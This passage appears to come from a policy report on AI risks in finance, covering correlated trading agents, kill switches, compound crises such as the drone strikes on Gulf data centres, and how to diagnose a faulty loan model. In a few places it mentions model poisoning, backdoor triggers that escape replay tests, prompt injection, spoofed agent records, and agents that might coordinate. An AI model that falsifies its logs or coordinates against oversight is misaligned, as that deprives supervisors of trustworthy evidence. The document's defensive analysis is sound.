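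METR has documented dozens of other such incidents across the major AI companies, not only at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants the companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious.

### Herding among language-model traders

Economists studied herding long before language models existed. In the classic laboratory experiments, people trade an asset one after another. Each gets a private clue about its value and can see what earlier traders did. A trader herds by ignoring the clue and doing what most earlier traders did.

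Hansen and Lee repeated such experiments with language models in a study for the Federal Reserve, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). The models relied mainly on their private clues and made more rational decisions than the human participants had. This suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer of the bubbles that grow because people copy one another. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in situations where that was the best choice.

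This is good evidence against the worry that models will imitate other traders more than people do. It is weaker evidence about common response, because traders in the experiment receive separate clues. In a real market, many copies of a model may read the same central bank statement. Suppose 51 traders each have a 70% chance of reading it correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority gets it wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If all 51 rely on copies of one model that always read it the same way, they are all wrong 30% of the time. This would not be herding in Hansen and Lee's sense, because each trader acted on its own reading.

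The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are working on a simulation that could test this more directly (BIS (2026), *Project Logos*). Language-model agents will manage portfolios in an artificial market, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of agents that follow fixed rules. The project's aims include finding out what makes the agents' decisions correlated, whether stress amplifies the effect and which interventions change it. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament that the work could also explore how to build public policy goals into agents' objectives (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The BIS has so far described the project's design but not any results, so the project does not yet support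 either side.

### How much authority agents have now

In November 2026 the FPC judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions that matter most to the financial system. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee warned that wider use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. It wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

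A survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, supports the committee's view. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Agents could act within defined restrictions at 46% of firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%, or about two firms. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The percentages are also shares of firms, not of transactions, so one large bank with conditional autonomy could matter more than fifty small ones.

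The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, has published 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter says they cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm can do well in all of these areas and still not know that its agents act at the same time as other firms' agents.

### Acceptable actions with a harmful total

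Suppose 50 asset managers each allow an agent to sell up to £40 million of bonds without approval, and the market can absorb £500 million in an hour before prices drop sharply. Each agent sells its full limit on one day in twenty, always in the first hour of trading. If the agents act independently, two or three sell on a typical day, and the chance that 13 or more sell, taking the total above £500 million, is under one in a million.

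Now suppose that half of each agent's selling days come from a signal that all 50 agents read the same way. Each firm still sees its agent sell on one day in twenty, within its limit and perhaps for a sensible reason. But on about six trading days a year, the agents together sell £2 billion, four times what the market can absorb. The FPC similarly warned that harm could arise even when every agent works as its owner intended.

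A shared log of the time, type and size of each action, and the model behind it, would let a supervisor see that 50 sales came within the same minute. The trading venue or the bank's own systems should write the log, because an agent's own records may be false. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined in the Hugging Face incident were spoofed. The supervisor would probably have to hold the log, because firms will not want rivals to see their trades, and agents with live access to one another's actions could use that access to coordinate. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. That would help after an obvious failure, but none of the 50 firms would recognise its own sale as a near miss.

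Lowering each firm's limit to £10 million would keep the total within £500 million. It would also block three-quarters of the selling on ordinary days, when the market could easily absorb it. A market-wide limit on selling by agents would interfere less often, but someone would have to decide whose orders go first. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among agents. An auction for the right to sell might work on a calm day, but in a crisis it could favour the firms with the most cash.

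Logs and limits depend on identifying agents. According to Business Quarter, firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. The FCA is planning a framework with industry and AI developers that covers these points, and Singapore's regulator has released open-source software for safeguards on financial agents. To detect agents responding in the same way, a supervisor would also need the name and version of each agent's model, which a firm may not know if it bought the agent from a software vendor.

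### Circuit breakers and kill switches

At a European Central Bank conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026, Breeden raised the idea of stopping agents across a whole market (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). She said that relying on a person to check every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank of England and its partners are therefore studying whether markets need "circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading market-wide", as quoted in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

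A circuit breaker pauses trading, usually for a fixed time after prices have moved by a set amount. US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A circuit breaker works whether the cause is common response, coordination or human panic, without anyone having to know which orders came from agents. But it acts only after the damage has begun, and it stops people as well as agents. Traders may also rush to sell as the price nears the threshold, or move to a market that is still open. Sterling trades through banks and platforms worldwide, so no single exchange could have halted its fall in 2016.

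A kill switch stops the agents themselves, so people can continue trading. A firm can switch off its own agents, and a provider can refuse requests from agents that use a faulty model, but someone has to know which agents to stop. A provider that can't tell trading agents from other users would have to withdraw the model from everyone, including hospitals that use it to summarise patients' notes.

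Stopping many agents at once can cause harm even when they are the ones misbehaving. An agent may have bought shares but not yet made the second trade that protects the firm if their price falls. Stopping the agents also removes buyers as well as sellers, so prices could fall further. If a bank's agents send 6,000 payments an hour and its staff can send only 300, stopping the agents leaves the bank 5,700 payments behind after the first hour. Other banks may be waiting for that money before they send their own payments.

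A partial stop avoids some of this. Firms could let agents finish the tasks they have started but begin no new ones, or allow only trades that reduce the firm's risk. A partial stop is reasonable if the agents have overreacted to bad news, but dangerous if somebody has tampered with the model, since an unfinished task may be the attack.

Stopping agents also does little good unless somebody uses the time to find the cause. OpenAI's shutdown of the shared service in early July blocked the weaknesses responders knew about, but the block lasted about a day after the tests resumed.

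### Severity settings

| Setting | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Dozens, at a few firms | Thousands, across the sector |
| Similarity | Different models and instructions | One model and version, with similar instructions |
| Authority to act | People approve each action | Agents pay or trade up to a high limit |
| Time to stop them | Minutes, with a switch that staff have tested | Days, because nobody knows whose agents they are |

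A small increase in the number of agents can have a large effect when they react to prices. Suppose that selling £100 million of a bond lowers its price by 1%, and that 1,000 agents each sell another £50,000 for every 1% fall. Their first reaction adds £50 million of sales, which lowers the price by a further 0.5% and leads to another £25 million, and so on. If each pound of sales triggers k pounds more, the total in millions of pounds is

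100 / (1 − k)

With 1,000 agents, k is 0.5 and the total is £200 million. With 1,800 agents, k is 0.9 and the total is £1 billion, so 80% more agents produce five times the selling. At 2,000 agents the selling would never die out, although in a real market buyers would return at some price or trading would stop.

Designers should allow for agents on different models failing together, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. They should also allow for copies of the same model behaving differently. For example, an exercise could have 60% of a sector's agents sell while the rest do nothing, so that firms comparing their agents' behaviour disagree about whether there is a fault.

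The October survey suggests that a scenario set in the present should mostly use agents that have authority to act only within fixed limits. The harm then comes from the combined effect of their actions, and no firm finds a broken rule to explain it. Agents with broad autonomy belong in a scenario set a few years ahead.

The time to stop the agents includes the time needed to notice the problem, decide to act and carry out the decision. In a fast market this may have to happen within minutes, so the exercise mainly tests whether anyone has the authority to halt trading without a meeting. A procurement scenario can run for weeks. Organisers could give one participant an alert that looks like a minor technical fault, like the one OpenAI's responders received on 27 June, and see whether it reaches anyone who has received a similar alert. If participants stop the agents, organisers can let the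 agents restart and have the same behaviour return a day later through another channel.

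## AI failure during another crisis

An AI failure that would be a nuisance in an ordinary week can do serious harm during a war, a heatwave or an epidemic, because the people needed to take over may be busy, ill or unable to get to work. A bank that stops its AI agents needs staff to send payments by hand, and a hospital that loses its model needs people to read patients' notes.

### How an AI failure and a crisis coincide

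A crisis can cause an AI failure, as when a drone hits a data centre and a bank's app goes down while its customers are trying to pay for fuel and flights out. An AI failure can also start the crisis. Suppose a fault makes a bank's AI payment agents hold back thousands of salaries on a Friday. Customers complain online, others conclude that the bank is in trouble and withdraw their savings, and by Monday the bank is short of cash while its engineers are still looking for the fault.

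An AI failure and another crisis can also have the same cause. In a heatwave, a data centre's cooling may not keep up, so the AI provider switches off some of its servers. The same heat sends more elderly patients to hospital. Doctors who use an AI model for summaries then wait longer for them on the day they have the most patients.

In other cases the AI failure has nothing to do with the crisis, but the crisis raises demand and removes the staff who would provide the fallback. If the amount of work rises by a fraction g and a fraction a of the staff are absent, those who remain can do this share of the work by hand:

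(1 − a) / (1 + g)

This assumes that a full team could just keep up with normal demand. Suppose a hospital group has 30 clerks who can each write ten summaries an hour, enough for the usual 300. During a flu epidemic, demand rises by 40% and a fifth of the clerks are ill, so the rest can write 240 of the 420 summaries needed, or 57%. A two-hour outage at the provider leaves 360 summaries unwritten, compared with none in an ordinary week. (The extra demand may also slow the provider down, as the section on rationed capacity explains.)

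A crisis also makes silent degradation harder to notice. The bank in the earlier monitoring example, which made 120 checks a month, took almost three months to detect a doubled error rate. If its staff can manage only 30 checks a month during an emergency, they will take nearly a year to detect it.

### Why multiplying the probabilities misleads

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a serious crisis in any month, and a 2% chance of an AI failure whether or not there is a crisis. The chance of both in the same month is

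0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

or about once in 83 years. If a crisis raises the chance of an AI failure to 10%, the result is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

or about once in 17 years. A firm that estimates the two risks separately and multiplies them therefore understates the joint risk by a factor of five.

Better records of AI failures do not solve this. If the chance is 2% in ordinary months and 10% in a crisis, the long-run average is 2.4% a month. Multiplying that by 5% gives 0.12%, still only about a quarter of the true figure. The firm needs to know how often its AI fails during crises, and it may have lived through only one or two. (A later section covers how to judge plausibility without such records.)

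In this example, only one month in twenty has a crisis, but about one AI failure in five happens during a crisis. If the fallback fails 5% of the time in ordinary months and half the time in a crisis, crises account for nearly three-quarters of the cases where the AI and its fallback fail together.

Multiplying can also overstate the risk. If a provider postpones its updates during a war, a faulty update becomes less likely than usual.

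### War damage to data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states. AWS reported that "objects" struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at about 4:30pm local time and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the power supply and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. The emergency services had a good reason to turn off the generators, unlike in the London outage, where the backup generators never received a start signal.

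Drones directly hit two AWS sites in the UAE, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the firefighting damaged some equipment, according to Fortune. AWS first attributed the disruption to drone strikes nearly 36 hours after reporting it, The Stack reports.

Adevărul's *Atacurile cu drone paralizează serviciile bancare din Emirate*, citing CNBC, lists the ride-hailing app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay among the affected services. Careem was working again by Tuesday. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and call centre were both unavailable, so customers couldn't phone the bank when the app failed. According to iTnews' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'*, the bank blamed a region-wide IT disruption but did not directly link it to AWS. The timing makes a link likely but doesn't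 prove one.

AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, but a UAE firm that kept its spare copy in Bahrain would have found damage there too. The software company Red Hat, which runs a service on AWS, told its customers to restore from remote backups, ideally in Europe (*AWS Outage* (2026)). The newsletter Outage Roundup (2026) points out that this was difficult for companies that must keep data in a particular country. Salesforce, which has such requirements, made extra backups of its UAE customers' data in Sweden.

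The damage caused permanent data loss as well as a long outage. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a second disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, and in April the whole Bahrain region became unavailable after trouble at another of its zones. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of its three UAE zones, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). AWS said the Bahrain damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that customers lost any data they had stored only in those places. Most Bahrain customers had moved out in the weeks between the first damage and the loss of the region. In September AWS was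 still repairing the other two UAE zones and gave no completion date. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that UAE officials have raised the idea of building data centres underground.

The known effects were on ordinary software. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS, but does not report whether the strikes affected it. The Gulf attacks are good evidence that a war can destroy the buildings where AI models run, and that a nearby backup may be lost too, but they are not a documented case of an AI model failing in a war.

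Claude did fail on Monday 2 March, but the strikes on AWS were probably not the cause. Anthropic posted its first notice at 11:49 UTC, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026), about 23 hours after the first strike. The blogger Vonng argues that this delay fits poorly with the strikes as the cause. The trouble was mainly with logging in, which is consistent with the surge in users that Anthropic blamed (see the section on rationed capacity). Two failures a day apart can be a coincidence, and an exercise could include one to see whether participants assume a link.

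### A heatwave and a ransomware attack

Hospitals have lost ordinary computer systems in similar circumstances. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in Britain first passed 40°C, Guy's and St Thomas', a large London hospital trust, lost both its data centres because their cooling failed. Staff went back to paper, and full recovery took weeks. Cooling also failed that day at London data centres used by Google Cloud and Oracle, so renting from a cloud company in the same city might not have helped.

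In May 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a ransomware attack led Ireland's public health service to shut down its computer systems nationwide. Hospitals cancelled appointments and wrote notes by hand while still treating Covid patients, and restoring the systems took about four months. The attack did not involve a language model, but a hospital that relied on one would have needed even more manual work.

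### How supervisors combine shocks

A compound scenario combines two or more shocks. In 2026, the European Central Bank asked 110 banks to write their own in a reverse stress test. Banks start with a loss and work out what could cause it, rather than calculating the loss from a given scenario as in an ordinary stress test. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This ratio compares a bank's highest-quality capital with its assets, weighted by risk. In past crises, it typically fell by about 2.25 to 2.5 points in a year when a country's banks lost capital.

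Banks could combine up to five triggers, such as a military conflict, sanctions and an energy shortage, and could not assume new government support. They also listed up to five operational disruptions that might accompany the scenario. Of the 110 banks, 86 named cyberattacks, 44 named disruption at outside suppliers, and 10 named damage to physical assets, the kind AWS suffered in the Gulf. None of the categories is specific to AI, so a failed model would presumably count as a supplier disruption.

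The operational disruptions did not count towards the 3 points, so a bank could list a failed supplier without working out how it would manage a wave of bad loans at the same time. The test is better evidence of which combinations banks consider relevant than of whether they could cope with them.

About 40% of the banks planned to respond by selling portfolios or other assets, and 47% by tightening lending standards. The ECB warned that these actions may work less well if many banks take them at once. Backup AI models may also work less well if every bank's plan names the same second provider. And 24% of the banks planned to relocate staff or have them work remotely, which is harder if the crisis has also disrupted networks and cloud services.

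In July 2026 the Bank of England judged that several weaknesses in the financial system were more likely to cause trouble at the same time than they had been in December. These included high share prices, government debt, risky lending and investors' borrowing, but not AI outages, and the Bank gave no probability. It warned, however, that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyberattacks, which could coincide with other stresses and make them worse. In its worst scenario for AI and cyber risk, suppliers may be unable to help all their affected clients at once. The Bank expects its future testing to give more weight to simultaneous disruption at many firms.

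### Unlikely stories and shared resources

Critics object that compound scenarios become unlikely stories that teach little. Each extra event makes a scenario less probable, and any organisation will fail if an exercise includes enough of them. The consultancy Verdantix's *Computer Viruses, Real Viruses And War* (2026) combines an AI model that finds software weaknesses, a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, without explaining why one would lead to another. If three unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening in a given month, all three coincide about once in 670 years, so participants who fail such an exercise can reasonably blame bad luck.

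Overlapping shocks do not always cause a disaster. In its November 2026 review, the ECB found that the euro area economy had been resilient that year to energy disruption, trade friction and extreme weather.

Supporters reply that a compound scenario tests resources that several plans share, such as staff, communications and manual capacity. Suppose a hospital's epidemic plan moves its 30 clerks to admissions, while its plan for an AI failure has the same 30 clerks writing summaries. Each plan works when exercised alone, and only a combined exercise shows that the clerks can't do both jobs. The same conflict would arise if a flood or a train crash had filled the hospital.

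The reply is persuasive only when the two shocks draw on the same resource. Verdantix's cruise ship would add little to a test of a bank's backup model, because the backup doesn't depend on the ship. This suggests that the second shock should remove the fallback the plan relies on.

| Fallback in the plan | Second shock | Why the two could coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do the work by hand | An epidemic | Illness raises demand and keeps staff at home |
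| A copy in a neighbouring region | A war or heatwave | Both regions are within its reach |
| A second provider | A power shortage | Both providers use data centres on the same grid |
| A call centre | A cloud outage | The phone system runs on the same cloud as the app |
| A small model on the firm's own computers | A flood | Water cuts power to the building and keeps technicians away |

To apply the rule, organisers find the fallback in the plan that staff would use first and identify what it needs to work. They then look for a crisis that could remove something it needs and has a believable link to the AI failure. If they can't find one, the fallback is probably a good choice, and they can test another weakness.

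An organiser can also abuse the rule by removing every fallback in turn until the participants lose. One shock besides the AI failure is usually enough, and it can leave part of the fallback in place so that participants still have decisions to make. For example, a hospital with half its clerks has to decide which summaries to write first.

### Severity settings

The time between the two shocks may matter more than their size. An exercise in which both arrive together tests how managers divide staff and attention in the first hours, while one with a three-week gap tests whether they use that time to prepare. After the first damage in Bahrain, customers had several weeks to move their data before the cloud region became unavailable. An exercise designer could give participants a similar warning without telling them that a second strike is coming.

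Absence and extra demand need separate settings because their effects multiply. With 10% more work and 10% of staff away, the remaining staff can do 82% of the work by hand, compared with 47% when there is 50% more work and 30% of staff are away.

Designers should also decide how much to tell participants about the cause. In the Gulf, customers waited nearly 36 hours for AWS to confirm the drone strikes. Participants who receive only a notice about "power issues" must choose between waiting for a repair and moving everything abroad, which might break their data rules.

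## Telling a model fault from bad data, an integration bug or an attack

Finding the cause of a failure can take even longer when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers. Suppose a bank uses a rented model to assess applications for personal loans. It normally refuses 2% of creditworthy applicants by mistake, and one week the figure jumps to 8%. At least four causes could produce that jump:

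- A model fault: the provider's latest change makes the model misread applications that list more than one source of income.
- Bad data: a credit agency starts sending monthly instead of yearly income, so a salary of £36,000 reaches the model as £3,000.
- An integration bug, which is a fault in the software that connects the bank's systems to the model: the program cuts off long applications before the page that lists savings.
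- An attack: somebody has poisoned the model, or has hidden instructions in a document that it reads (a technique called prompt injection).

The refusal letters look the same whether the cause is a model fault, bad data, an integration bug or an attack. AI providers have similar trouble diagnosing their own systems. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 and found that one symptom often had several possible causes. Strange answers could come from faulty chips, wrong settings, defects in the code or a customer's misuse.

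### Who holds the evidence

The bank has the prompts, the applicants' data, the answers and a record of changes to its own software. It can't see the model's weights or the server logs, which show where each request went and which software handled it. The provider can, but it doesn't know which refusals were wrong, and privacy rules may stop its engineers from reading the prompts, as happened at Anthropic in 2025. Comparing cases from other banks would show whether the problem is wider, but those banks have little reason to publish their mistakes.

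The bank and the provider can therefore each have good reason to suspect the other. The bank knows it changed nothing that week, while the provider sees normal error rates and no complaints from anyone else.

### Five tests, from cheap to expensive

Before testing anything, staff should compare the model's raw answers with the decisions that reached customers. If the model recommended approval and the letter said no, the bug is in the bank's software. Otherwise they can work through these tests:

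| Test | If the answers are right | If the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replay saved requests that the model answered correctly last month | The model probably still works, so suspect new data or the bank's code | Old data and old code produced these requests, so suspect the provider |
| Run this week's applications with last month's data | Suspect the new data | Those data are not the cause |
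| Send this week's requests to a pinned older version | The change of version matters | Suspect the requests, servers that both versions use, or poison that both inherited |
| Send this week's requests to another company's model | The requests contain enough for a right answer, so bad data is less likely | Suspect the data or the prompt, unless both models make the same mistake |
| Ask other banks to assess the same applicants | Suspect something at the first bank | Suspect the shared model or a shared data supplier |

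A replay takes little effort, but only if the bank saved the complete text it sent to the model. A right answer rules out a problem in the model only for the kind of application replayed. If a backdoor's trigger first appeared in this week's applications, replaying last month's requests won't activate it.

Restoring old data takes longer because it requires a saved copy, and because some of the new refusals may be correct. If interest rates have risen, an applicant who could afford the loan last month may not be able to now.

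If the pinned version works, that doesn't prove the new version is defective. The bank's prompt may rely on behavior specific to the old version, in which case the provider could fairly call the failure an integration problem. Either way, the bank can stay on the old version while the two sides argue about the cause.

The comparison with other banks can take days, and lawyers have to agree to it. The first bank should send the applicants' details, with names changed, and let the others use their own software and data. If it sends its finished prompts instead, the prompts will have the same missing page or wrong income, and the model will fail at every bank.

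### How random variation confuses the results

A model can give different answers to the same request, so a single replay shows little. If a model normally refuses a borderline application wrongly 10% of the time, one wrong refusal is unremarkable. Four or more in five replays would happen by chance only about once in every 2,200 sets of five. Customers can often reduce the randomness through a setting, but some variation may remain because of how the servers group and process requests.

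Staff should replay all the applications from a given day and compare the refusal rate with the original one. Replaying only the refusals that customers complained about can mislead them. If a fault makes the model refuse affected applicants 30% of the time, about 70% of the wrong refusals will come out right on replay, and the fault will seem to have gone away.

Faults on a few servers are easy to miss. When Anthropic's software was misrouting 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a customer who replayed 200 requests would have had a 20% chance of never reaching a wrong server. A customer who did reach one would probably have seen only one or two odd results.

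### Weighing the four causes

Since no single test is decisive, investigators can give each cause a starting probability and update it after each result, using Bayes' rule:

new probability of a cause = (old probability × chance of the result if that cause is true) / (the sum of the same product for every cause)

The bank's engineers first suspect their own software. They then ask other banks to assess the same applicants, and the model wrongly refuses them there too. This result would be very unlikely if the bug were in the first bank's software, and slightly more likely if the data were bad, because several banks may buy from the same credit agency. It is what we would expect from a model fault. An attack could also explain it, but only if the attacker reached the shared model and not just the first bank.

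| Cause | Before | Chance of this result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration bug | 50% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Bad data | 25% | 0.10 | 0.025 | 10% |
| Model fault | 20% | 0.90 | 0.180 | 71% |
| Attack | 5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 10% |

The products add up to 0.255, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. A model fault is now the leading explanation, but the probability of an attack has doubled to about 10% because the result made the bank's two previous leading explanations much less likely. An attack is now about one-seventh as probable as a model fault, down from one-quarter. The 0.50 is also a guess. If attackers nearly always targeted the shared model, a figure of 0.90 would put the probability of an attack at 16%.

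Another test can make the cause uncertain again. Suppose the bank tries an older pinned version, and it wrongly refuses the same people. The engineers might put the chance of this result at 0.15 if the cause is a model fault, 0.70 if it is an attack (since poisoning can survive from one version to the next) and 0.95 if it is bad data or a bug at the bank. The probability of a model fault then falls to 29%, while that of an attack rises to 19% and those of the other two causes rise to 26% each. This calculation assumes that the two test results are independent for any given cause. It also assumes that only one of the four causes is present, although a bank could have two problems in the same week.

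### Base rates and their limits

The starting probabilities above are invented, and a real bank would want to base them on past incidents. On 16 November 2026 the European Central Bank published Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026), an analysis of cyber risk and AI. CNA (2026) reports that around one-fifth of the cyber incidents at euro area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026 originated at outside providers. Malicious actions accounted for a "relatively small share" of the major incidents. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026) concludes that nobody should automatically treat an IT fault as an attack.

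The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives more detail for the EU's whole financial sector, including insurers and investment firms. Of 3,383 major incidents, 10% were related to cybersecurity and 29% came from failures at third parties. A third of the attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic and would not make a working model refuse the wrong people. Without them, the cybersecurity share falls to about 7%, not far from the 5% in the example.

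That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the incidents qualified as major because of downtime or the number of customers and transactions affected, so the records favour visible failures. Firms may have recorded a well-hidden attack as a system malfunction, or never noticed it. One event can also produce dozens of reports when many small banks share a supplier, so the percentages reflect the number of reports more than the number of separate causes.

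Past rates may also be out of date. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's banking supervision, said attacks had become noticeably faster and more severe in a year, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مسؤولة في «المركزي الأوروبي» تحذِّر من تصاعد الهجمات السيبرانية على بنوك المنطقة*, which cites Reuters. The ECB expects AI to make attacks cheaper and faster still (EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026)).

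Microsoft's incidents are closer in subject, though they predate today's models. Of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, 27.2% came from infrastructure, 24.5% from configuration, 21.5% from code bugs, 14.1% from customers' incorrect use and 12.7% from operating errors. The list has no separate category for attacks. It also leaves out bugs that customers found and fixed themselves, so a bank can't use it to estimate how often its own software is at fault.

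### Diagnosing failures in agents

An agent handling the loan may take dozens of steps, such as fetching documents, calculating income and checking the lending rules. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an ordinary program can report an error where it fails, while an agent may continue without reporting one and produce a wrong result. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the log of a failed run and identify the step that caused the failure.

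Current models are poor at finding the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a standard collection of failed multi-agent runs. On short logs, averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, found the right step 52% of the time, compared with roughly 11% for random guessing. On long logs, averaging 29 steps, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found it 39% of the time, compared with roughly 3% for guessing. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 82% of the long logs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, which would make Opus 4.8's lead over the next model in finding the step a single log. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that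 every method it compares identifies the agent more often than the step.

Missing evidence makes diagnosis worse. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received and produced. With those records and the correct answer to the task, their standard method identified the agent responsible for the failure 65.9% of the time and the step responsible 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, it identified the step only 17% of the time. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, as in the bank's replay, raised accuracy on the step from 30.3% to 33.3%. Experts found the task difficult too. When they first labelled the runs independently, their agreement on the step was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

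A provider may be able to do better than its customers because it has access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a closed model doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open-weight models while the models read the logs. For one model with 7 billion weights, this identified the step in 48% of short logs, compared with 14% for the best method that only asked the model.

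None of these experiments tested whether a failure came from an agent's own mistake, a faulty server or a poisoned model. Automated diagnosis can help staff decide which agent's log to read first, but a score of 82% doesn't measure how often it would correctly answer the bank's question.

### Deciding before the cause is known

A wrong diagnosis can prolong the harm. Suppose the bank gets 1,000 creditworthy applicants a day, so the fault causes 60 extra wrong refusals daily. If the cause is the credit agency's data but the bank blames the model and spends ten days replacing it, another 600 people are wrongly refused and the new model has the same problem. If the bank wrongly blames its own software, its engineers rewrite working code while other banks get no warning. Mistaking an attack for an ordinary fault may be worse, because a routine repair can leave the attacker with access.

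Several decisions can't wait for the diagnosis. The bank can have a person review every refusal while approvals continue as normal, which limits the harm whatever the cause. It should copy the prompts, answers, data and version names before anyone repairs anything. Managers also have to decide when to warn the provider and other banks, and whether a 10% chance of an attack is enough to change passwords and restrict access. (A later section covers a US exercise on AI security incidents.)

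Saving evidence early matters because providers often restore service before they understand the fault, and a bank that waits may no longer be able to test it. At Microsoft, engineers resolved 7.6% of the severe incidents by changing code, although code bugs had caused about three times that share. They rolled back to an earlier state in 15.2% of cases and improvised a fix in 22.4%, while 19.7% cleared up on their own.

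### Reporting duties

The bank may also have to notify a regulator before it knows the cause.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms, after a major technology incident | First report within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours of that; a final report within a month of the update | 17 January 2025 |
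| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 if someone may have died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 originally, now less clear |
| FCA general notification rule | UK financial firms | Immediately, if information reasonably suggests serious harm to customers | Already in force |
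| Bank of England incident rules | UK clearing houses, securities depositories and major payment systems | A standard report once an incident passes a threshold | 18 March 2027 |

DORA requires the root cause only in the final report, so a firm has about five weeks from noticing the incident to find it. It is less clear whether wrong refusals count as a major incident when nothing has stopped working. They might qualify because of the number of customers affected or damage to the bank's reputation, for example after repeated complaints. The European Supervisory Authorities found that about 16% of major incidents in 2025 met the reputation test.

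The AI Act covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and a bank that builds such a system on a rented model may itself count as the provider. If it only uses another company's system and that company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the duty to report passes to the bank (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*). Until providers have informed the authorities, the Act also forbids them to alter a system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause, so a hasty repair could break the law.

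Wrong refusals count as a serious incident under the Act only in some cases, most likely when they breach fundamental rights, for instance if the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group. According to Latham & Watkins, the Commission proposed in draft guidance that Article 73 should cover only such breaches in sectors where equivalent reporting rules already exist.

The reporting rules' starting date is less clear. The European Commission originally said August 2026. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 then postponed the duties on high-risk systems (A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)), and the earlier one applies to credit assessment. Article 73 is in a separate chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties, so a bank should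 get legal advice before assuming that it has until December 2027.

In Britain, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* policy statement sets out the rules for clearing houses and payment systems. The Bank developed the proposals with the PRA and the FCA, and respondents asked for closer alignment with DORA. Without that alignment, a bank operating in both London and Frankfurt could have to report the same unexplained refusals in two formats and on two timetables.

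## Judging how plausible a scenario is without loss records

Reports filed under these rules should eventually show how often AI services fail and what the failures cost. For now, the public record consists mostly of outages, plus a few less visible faults that providers chose to describe. Exercise designers still have to decide which scenarios to test and how severe to make them.

### What "severe but plausible" means

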